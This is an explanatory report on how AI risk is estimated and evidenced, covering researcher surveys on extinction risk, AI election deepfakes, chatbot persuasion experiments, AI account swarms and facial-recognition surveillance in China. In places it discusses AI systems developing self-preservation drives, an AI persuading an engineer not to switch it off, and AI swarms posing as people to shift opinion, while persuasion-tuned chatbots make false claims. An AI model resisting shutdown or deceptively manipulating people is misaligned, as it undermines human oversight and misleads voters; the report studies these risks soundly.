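Most people invited to take either survey didn't reply. When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, summarised the 2023 results, a reader objected that only 15 percent had replied and that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The researchers who ran it had checked for this and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but two people of the same age and job can still differ in how much they worry. In the extreme case, if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation put the risk below 10 percent, only about 5 percent of all those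 invited would put it at 10 percent or more. The true share is probably much higher, but nobody knows by how much. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If Hubinger is typical of them, including more of them would raise the estimate.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed the question. In reply to doubts about the method, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about extinction or something like it in four different wordings. Three produced a median estimate of 5 percent and one a median of 10 percent, so it is unlikely that a single odd phrase caused the result. But all four wordings prompted people to think about extinction or something close to it. In a separate study, which Portfolio also describes, more than 4,000 AI researchers could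 answer in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

The researchers in the fourth survey were also more concerned about other dangers. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70 percent were as concerned about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and 46 percent about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, most of whom saw the main risks in how people use AI and what it does to society.

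These answers are consistent with the 10 percent, but they weaken the case for citing the survey as proof that AI researchers hold the existential view, because that view is also about priorities. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of respondents chose a faster one and 34 percent chose a slower one.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts who dismiss the risk are familiar with the case for it. (P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major AI conference, and 111 took part, again about 10 percent. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

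Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its owners can always switch off, while people in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The groups overlapped more than this suggests. Forty-three percent agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

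Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the theory behind Hinton's premise that a system with almost any goal would benefit from control. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says that 21 percent "had heard of" the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts also tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

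Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts them.

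Field's own experiment also gives the explanation little support. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings barely changed anyone's opinions. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation should have made more difference. But the experiment doesn't refute Field, because a five-minute excerpt can't replace knowledge of the subject, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

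### Superforecasters and specialists

A superforecaster is someone whose predictions about world events were consistently among the most accurate in forecasting contests. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a government falls, a forecaster who gave that a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 60 percent scores 0.16. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters less and less.

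In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the same existential risks. Kauk reports that the superforecasters' estimates were roughly a tenth of the specialists'.

Neither group is clearly more credible. The superforecasters proved their skill on questions such as elections and wars, which have plenty of precedents and known outcomes within months or a few years. The specialists know the technology better, but many people choose to study a danger because they already fear it.

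The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This is evidence against one natural explanation for the gap, that superforecasters expect AI to progress slowly. Perhaps a person can expect fast progress and still doubt that it ends in extinction. But the tournament and the 2026 panel were years apart, and some superforecasters may have changed their minds about extinction as well.

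### What a figure refers to

Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated in 2023 that there was about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent, and gave the same figure for the chance that most people would die, with some overlap between the two. A journalist could therefore accurately report either 50 or 20 percent as his estimate of "doom". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This sounds more urgent, but it gives no probability, and losing control is a different outcome from dying.

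The estimates that followed Coxon's resignation also differ in what they assume. Besides Hubinger's, *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another survey, used a much lower threshold for disaster. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual.

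| Source | Outcome | Time span | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Extinction | None | Someone builds a superintelligence | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
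| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 5 years | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Irving's 50 percent and the survey's 10 percent are closer than they look. Someone who agreed with Irving but saw only a 40 percent chance that anyone would build a superintelligence would put the overall risk from it at 20 percent. Williams describes what he thinks will happen if nobody acts, so he could predict a much lower risk if he expected governments to step in. The 272 experts weren't predicting extinction. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question, described in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, about a much worse catastrophe, but even that would leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive.

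Small changes in wording can shift researchers' answers by decades. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2042. When it asked when people could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. It is hard to see why machines better and cheaper at every task would need another 56 years to be capable of every job. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own field, their estimates of extinction are unlikely to be more reliable.

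Readers can also mistake what forecasters predicted. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a correction to one of the institute's reports. The experts had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would later say the "rapid" scenario came closest to what had happened by 2030, but the report had appeared to give a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by then. These are different forecasts, because someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree.

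Ten people who say 10 percent are also not ten independent measurements, because people can influence one another's estimates. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he settled on 10 to 20 percent after considering other people's opinions. The choice of interviewees also affects which estimates get reported. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. In them, Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. Palisade Research, which made the films, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

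Asking an AI system doesn't help either. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models had probably learned from human writing, including the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who gets 10 percent from three chatbots might mistake this for agreement among experts, but researchers are far more divided than the models.

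### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class, but there is no such class for superintelligence because humanity has never built one. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if none like it ever has, by calculating its path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI system will do. That leaves personal judgement, which people have reason to trust when the person has a good record on similar questions, and nobody has a record on extinction.

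Waiting for the outcome won't show which forecasters judged the risk better. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, a forecaster who had said 10 percent would score 0.01 and one who had said 1 percent would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and a single case isn't enough evidence to rank the forecasters. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

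Forecasters can at least test themselves on questions that will be settled sooner. The institute's 2026 panel also predicted the longest software task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But a good forecast here wouldn't show that someone can predict extinction, which also depends on the systems' goals and how people respond.

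The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a safety programme would cost one dollar per person and reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Suppose also that the government values a life at a million dollars, less than many governments do. If the risk is *p*, the programme lowers each person's chance of dying by *p*/10, which is worth $100,000 × *p*. That is more than a dollar whenever *p* is above one in 100,000. A government that rejected the programme because extinction was too unlikely would be implicitly assuming a probability below that.

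This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate the risk is neutral. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it doesn't make the survey's 10 percent more accurate. The government could also reject the programme because it doubted the promised reduction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spend on resilience, which is worthwhile at almost any probability. Their objection is strongest where a policy would restrict what people may build or publish, because people who lose a freedom are entitled to reasons they can examine, and they can't examine someone's gut feeling. A rough estimate may be enough for a cheap programme that restricts nobody.

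### What the estimates imply for priorities

The quartiles of AI Impacts' 2024 sample are 1, 10 and 25 percent. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the figure Scripps News gives, these amount to 83 million, 830 million and about 2.1 billion expected deaths. Expected deaths are an average over possible futures, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 83 million people, although the two futures would be very different.

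If a harm smaller than extinction were certain to kill 10 million people unless governments acted, a policy that saved half of them would save 5 million lives. For comparison, the table shows the expected number of lives a policy against AI extinction would save, depending on how much of the risk it removed. For example, removing 10 percent of a 10 percent risk would lower it to 9 percent.

| Estimated risk | Policy removes 10% of it | Policy removes 1% of it | Policy removes 0.1% of it |
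|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 million | 830,000 | 83,000 |
| 10% | 83 million | 8.3 million | 830,000 |
| 25% | 208 million | 21 million | 2.1 million |

The choice of estimate changes the ranking only in the middle column. If the AI policy removes a tenth of the risk, it saves more than 5 million lives even at the lowest estimate, and if it removes only a thousandth, the certain harm ranks first even at the highest. To rank first, the policy has to remove at least 0.6 percent of the risk if the estimate is 10 percent, 6 percent if it is 1 percent, and 60 percent if it is 0.1 percent. A tenfold disagreement like the one between superforecasters and specialists can therefore reverse the ranking.

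These totals are too high because AI Impacts' question included futures in which people survive but lose power, though they are too low for anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent. Counting those generations could make even a tiny probability of extinction outweigh every certain harm, which many people take as a reason to distrust the method. The totals also leave out most of what the freedoms-and-democracy view is about. Someone would have to decide how many deaths a rigged election was equivalent to before adding it to the table, and expertise in AI doesn't help with that decision.

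How much a policy would reduce the risk matters as much as the size of the risk, but it gets far less attention. Some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI, as a reader of Hanania's essay pointed out, so a low estimate doesn't show that policy is unnecessary. Nor does a high risk mean that a policy would work. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That is a reason to fund research that might produce a plan, but it also makes it hard to tell which column of the table the research belongs in.

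## What evidence is there that AI damages elections and public debate?

Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, but researchers can count fake videos and test whether a chatbot changes people's minds. It is much harder to find out whether fake videos or chatbots have changed an election result.

AI might damage elections and public debate in three ways. A campaign could deceive voters with false content, such as a fake video of its opponent insulting veterans. It could use chatbots to persuade voters one at a time, perhaps without saying anything untrue. Or fakes could become so common that voters stop believing true evidence, and a politician filmed taking a bribe could escape blame by claiming that the video was AI-generated.

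### The fakes of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a wave of political deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he typed, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that the same trick would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting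 the word "not" out of a real video. In the US election, fact-checkers at the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

The most notorious deepfake of the year was a phone call that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator could have made the same recording. AI did little to spread two major falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, one about people eating pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes.

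Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to demand. People readily accept even a crude fake that fits what they already believe, and making it perfect won't convince the other side. That seems right about most known cases, but a database can only contain fakes that somebody noticed, and the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be in it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many entries may be missing. They also compared the cost of making one fake, while AI's biggest saving may be in making a thousand versions of it.

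Romania is often cited as a counterexample, though nobody has established that AI was responsible for the first-round winner's success in its 2024 presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled that round in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had won it following a surge of attention on TikTok. Romania's president released intelligence documents describing coordinated accounts and paid influencers. The court's ruling mentioned AI, along with other digital technology and undeclared funding, but did not identify particular AI-made content or show that it had won Georgescu votes. The case does show that online manipulation can lead a court to cancel an election.

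### The American midterms of 2026

In 2026, American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on political ads made with AI rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. One of these ads showed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

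The total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. It estimates what sponsors spent on each ad, so it doesn't show how much they spent on AI. Some of the ads are complete fabrications, but Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) explains that others only use AI to improve the picture. The researchers identify AI through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls their count an underestimate.

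Talarico and El-Sayed both won. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A Democratic strategist thought the ads failed partly because they were so absurd. One Texas voter remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but nothing else about the ads he had seen.

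The video could still have cost El-Sayed thousands of votes without costing him the seat, because the Democrats did very well nationally. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see it. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) describes a New York University study suggesting that such ads are better at raising money and getting supporters to vote than at changing whom people vote for.

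Campaigns had powerful AI tools but made fakes that viewers could recognise. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make this material, found that they often keep the use of AI obvious to protect their reputations and reduce their legal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on how hard it is to get any falsehood in front of people. The difference matters for predicting the next election, because campaigns restrained by fear of consequences may become less restrained when those consequences turn out to be mild. No general federal law requires a label on AI ads, and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of the 220 ads identified by 11 October carried one. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers "will not be able to tell the difference".

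Foreign governments also used AI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October report that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles. The operatives deceived editors at real news outlets into publishing some of them. But most of the articles were about US-Iran relations, not the midterms, and US intelligence agencies found little foreign interference overall. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered vote counts.

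Few reports of interference in an election may also mean that fewer people were looking for it. The US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between federal agencies and their partners in the states and industry. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports research showing that election officials need more money and expertise to deal with AI. Some foreign operations become known only years later.

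### Conversations that change minds

The experiments on persuasion are more worrying than the record on fake videos. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes the largest one, which recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

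On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved them by nearly 12. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information added less than half a point to its persuasiveness, though people often worry that AI will study each voter and find the argument that works on them. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, made more difference. It accounted for a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size.

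This kind of improvement doesn't require a large company. The researchers had a small open-source model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to persuade. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, and it beat storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate, but when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combination of methods, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

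The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods may appear because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of true ones.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments in which people were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. Among roughly 2,300 Americans, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved the other side's voters about 10 points. The effect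 was perhaps smaller in America because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

These effects are larger than video advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the change lasted more than a month. The chatbots again used mainly facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Two campaigns that used the same chatbot in the same way could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

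Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. In text conversations, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Of the people who opposed a policy before talking to AI, 48 percent supported it afterwards.

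Next, the researchers let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims.

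The result also held for donations. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months after the first.

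This is some of the best evidence for Hinton's premise that a capable AI could get its way by talking. But changing a stranger's opinion about a policy is different from persuading an engineer not to switch off a dangerous machine. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from producing claims faster than people can, and the engineer could take a day to check them.

### Could chatbots swing a close election?

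A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of voters a campaign reaches. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose that a campaign there had used persuasive chatbots and its opponent had not, and that a shift of one point means that one in every hundred people reached changes sides. Each of them changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The change in the margin is therefore:

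voters × share reached × shift × 2

The table uses the 1.9 points that remained after several months and the 12.9 points measured straight after the conversation. Its figure for the largest audience comes from a survey in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race.

| Share of voters reached | Change in margin, 1.9-point shift | Change in margin, 12.9-point shift |
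|---|---|---|
| 1% (50,000 people) | 1,900 votes | 12,900 votes |
| 5% (250,000 people) | 9,500 votes | 64,500 votes |
| 20% (1 million people) | 38,000 votes | 258,000 votes |

With the smaller shift, the campaign would have had to reach about 310,000 people, or 6 percent of voters, to reverse the result. If it had reached voters just before they voted and the effect had not faded, it would have had to reach fewer than 1 percent of them.

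Both figures make the task look easier than it would be. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will still vote for the other candidate. The table shows shifts in opinions about policies, and Lin and colleagues found much smaller shifts in opinions about American presidential candidates. An opponent would probably use chatbots too, and most elections aren't nearly as close as Georgia's.

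The participants' situation also differed from that of voters. They had signed up for paid online studies, and in the 2026 experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more wary than voters would be. But a voter who gets a text message from a campaign's chatbot can delete it. The data also leave out people who won't discuss politics with a machine, who may be harder to persuade.

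The one in five voters in the survey planned to consult AI themselves, and an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to persuade them. Only 1 percent of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but about two in five had already received election details in an AI summary of search results. Groups on the left and right now advise candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them, and the companies that run the chatbots could bias those answers more directly. A slight bias in answers that millions of people ask for might matter more than a very persuasive argument that few people stay to hear, but these experiments didn't measure that.

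### Swarms of AI accounts

AI could also influence people who never talk to a chatbot, by making an opinion look more popular than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that run many social media accounts together. Older bots tend to repeat the same message, which makes them easy to catch. Each agent in a swarm could have its own personality, memory and writing style, and change its approach when a message failed. For example, before a local vote on a school funding plan, fifty accounts could spend months posing as parents and chatting about football and homework, then turn against the plan one after another. Real parents might conclude that most of their neighbours opposed it.

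Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, is one of the co-authors, so this is a danger that people on both sides take seriously.

Evidence supports parts of the warning. Researchers have found that AI lets propagandists produce more without losing credibility, and that people can rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being instructed to. The claim that swarms will shift the beliefs of whole populations is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the swarms' "ultimate impact is not predetermined".

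UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) describes a partial test from the midterms, in which Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states. Cyabra classified 19,300 of some 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated, and linked roughly one post in nine to such activity. In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates' posts. Yet posts by real users received 99.8 percent of all views on X. Three groups of accounts linked to China also had limited reach, since most of their attention came from within their own circles.

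This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that reaching an audience is harder than producing falsehoods. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because Cyabra didn't find out who ran the networks, and people operated some of the fake profiles themselves. Cyabra also looks for signs such as accounts repeating the same points or posting at the same moment, which a well-designed swarm would avoid.

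Evidence from the United States may not apply elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument about demand applies best where the race is close, voters are polarised and the main parties can reach them equally well. In a country where one party can afford far more outreach than its rivals, or where few journalists check claims, the same tools might do more damage. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

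### When true evidence looks fake

Even a fake that fools nobody can help liars dismiss real evidence, because it reminds people that any video might be fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. The crowd was real, and thousands of people saw it in person.

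The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. The denial won back more support than an apology or silence when the report was in writing, but it mostly failed when there was a video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

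These reassuring results about video come from experiments run before convincing fakes were cheap to make. People may have believed the videos because they assumed video was hard to forge, and fewer people can assume that now. Asking a chatbot isn't a dependable way to check whether a video is real. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

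Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is the slow erosion of people's "trust in institutions", which election results can't show. He may be right, but this is the hardest of the claims to test. Warnings about deepfakes, such as the advertisements Hinton proposed, could cause some of the same distrust. Narayanan and Kapoor blame distrust of the media on political polarisation, and add that the collapse of newspapers' income has damaged the information people receive. Both trends began long before AI could generate videos. To separate AI's effect from theirs, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and record which fakes and warnings they had seen.

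## What evidence is there that AI narrows civil liberties?

Elections protect people less if they are afraid to meet, protest or criticise the government between votes. AI could narrow those freedoms by making it cheap to watch everybody, a danger that Hinton has called more urgent than AI takeover. It could also lead officials to arrest people or demand money from them because of a calculation that nobody checked. The strongest evidence about surveillance comes from China. In democracies, the best-documented harms are wrongful arrests and false debts, and official policy often caused more of the harm than AI did.

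### How AI removes the labour from surveillance

The number of people a state could watch used to be limited by the number of watchers it had. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million. Following one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Even if all 91,000 had done nothing else, they could have followed only about 22,000 people, or roughly one East German in 750. The Stasi relied on informants to watch many of the others.

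Surveillance involves collecting information, identifying the people in it, ranking them by how much they interest the authorities, and acting on the result. Cameras automated the collection decades ago, but people still had to look at the recordings. Facial-recognition software now does much of that work. It turns each face into a list of numbers. Photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so the software compares the list for a face on camera with those for stored photographs and reports close matches.

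Even a small error rate matters when software scans a large crowd. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people at a demonstration, ten of whom are wanted by the police, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. Police can manage these errors if they check every alert, but if they detain everyone the software flags, most of the people they detain will be innocent.

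Software that can identify faces can combine sightings with other records. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) describe camera networks that track a person across a city, and systems that assign people "threat rankings" based on their friends, speech, online activity and shopping. Harrison and Wisniak are campaigning against these tools, and they concede that abuses are very hard to document. Their list includes both tools that governments are known to have used and tools that governments could use.

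People still have to act on the software's output, but a ranking lets a small police force concentrate on the few people it most wants to stop. And if people believe the cameras will identify them, many will stay at home even if no officer visits them.

### Police AI and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. The four economists searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. Under one contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The economists measured unrest using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from a database compiled from news reports.

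Police bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the three months after local unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This change in hiring is direct evidence that AI replaces some of the labour of watching people.

Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests, much as hospitals might seem to cause illness. So the researchers used the weather, which no police chief controls. When there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether it would also break out in a particular prefecture (an area roughly the size of a city and its surroundings). The researchers then asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial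 recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here *b* is the effect of favourable weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and *c* is how much that effect changes when the prefecture has more. They measured everything in standard deviations (typical amounts of variation from the average). They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so one extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, to 0.69.

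| What local agencies had bought | Effect of favourable weather with an average amount | Effect with one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% (could be chance) |

The last row checks whether the results could arise because well-run prefectures both buy new technology and have calmer residents. If so, facial recognition bought by hospitals should have been associated with the same fall in unrest, and it wasn't. High-resolution cameras had no detectable effect without facial recognition, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

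In the study, AI reduced the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather in China by a quarter, but more AI made almost no difference in average weather. The study therefore doesn't show that AI cut protest overall by a quarter. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott, although the results were similar for each kind. The main estimate is also rather imprecise, as it is significant at the 10 percent level rather than the stricter 5 percent level that is usual. It does meet the 5 percent level once the researchers allow for differences in population size.

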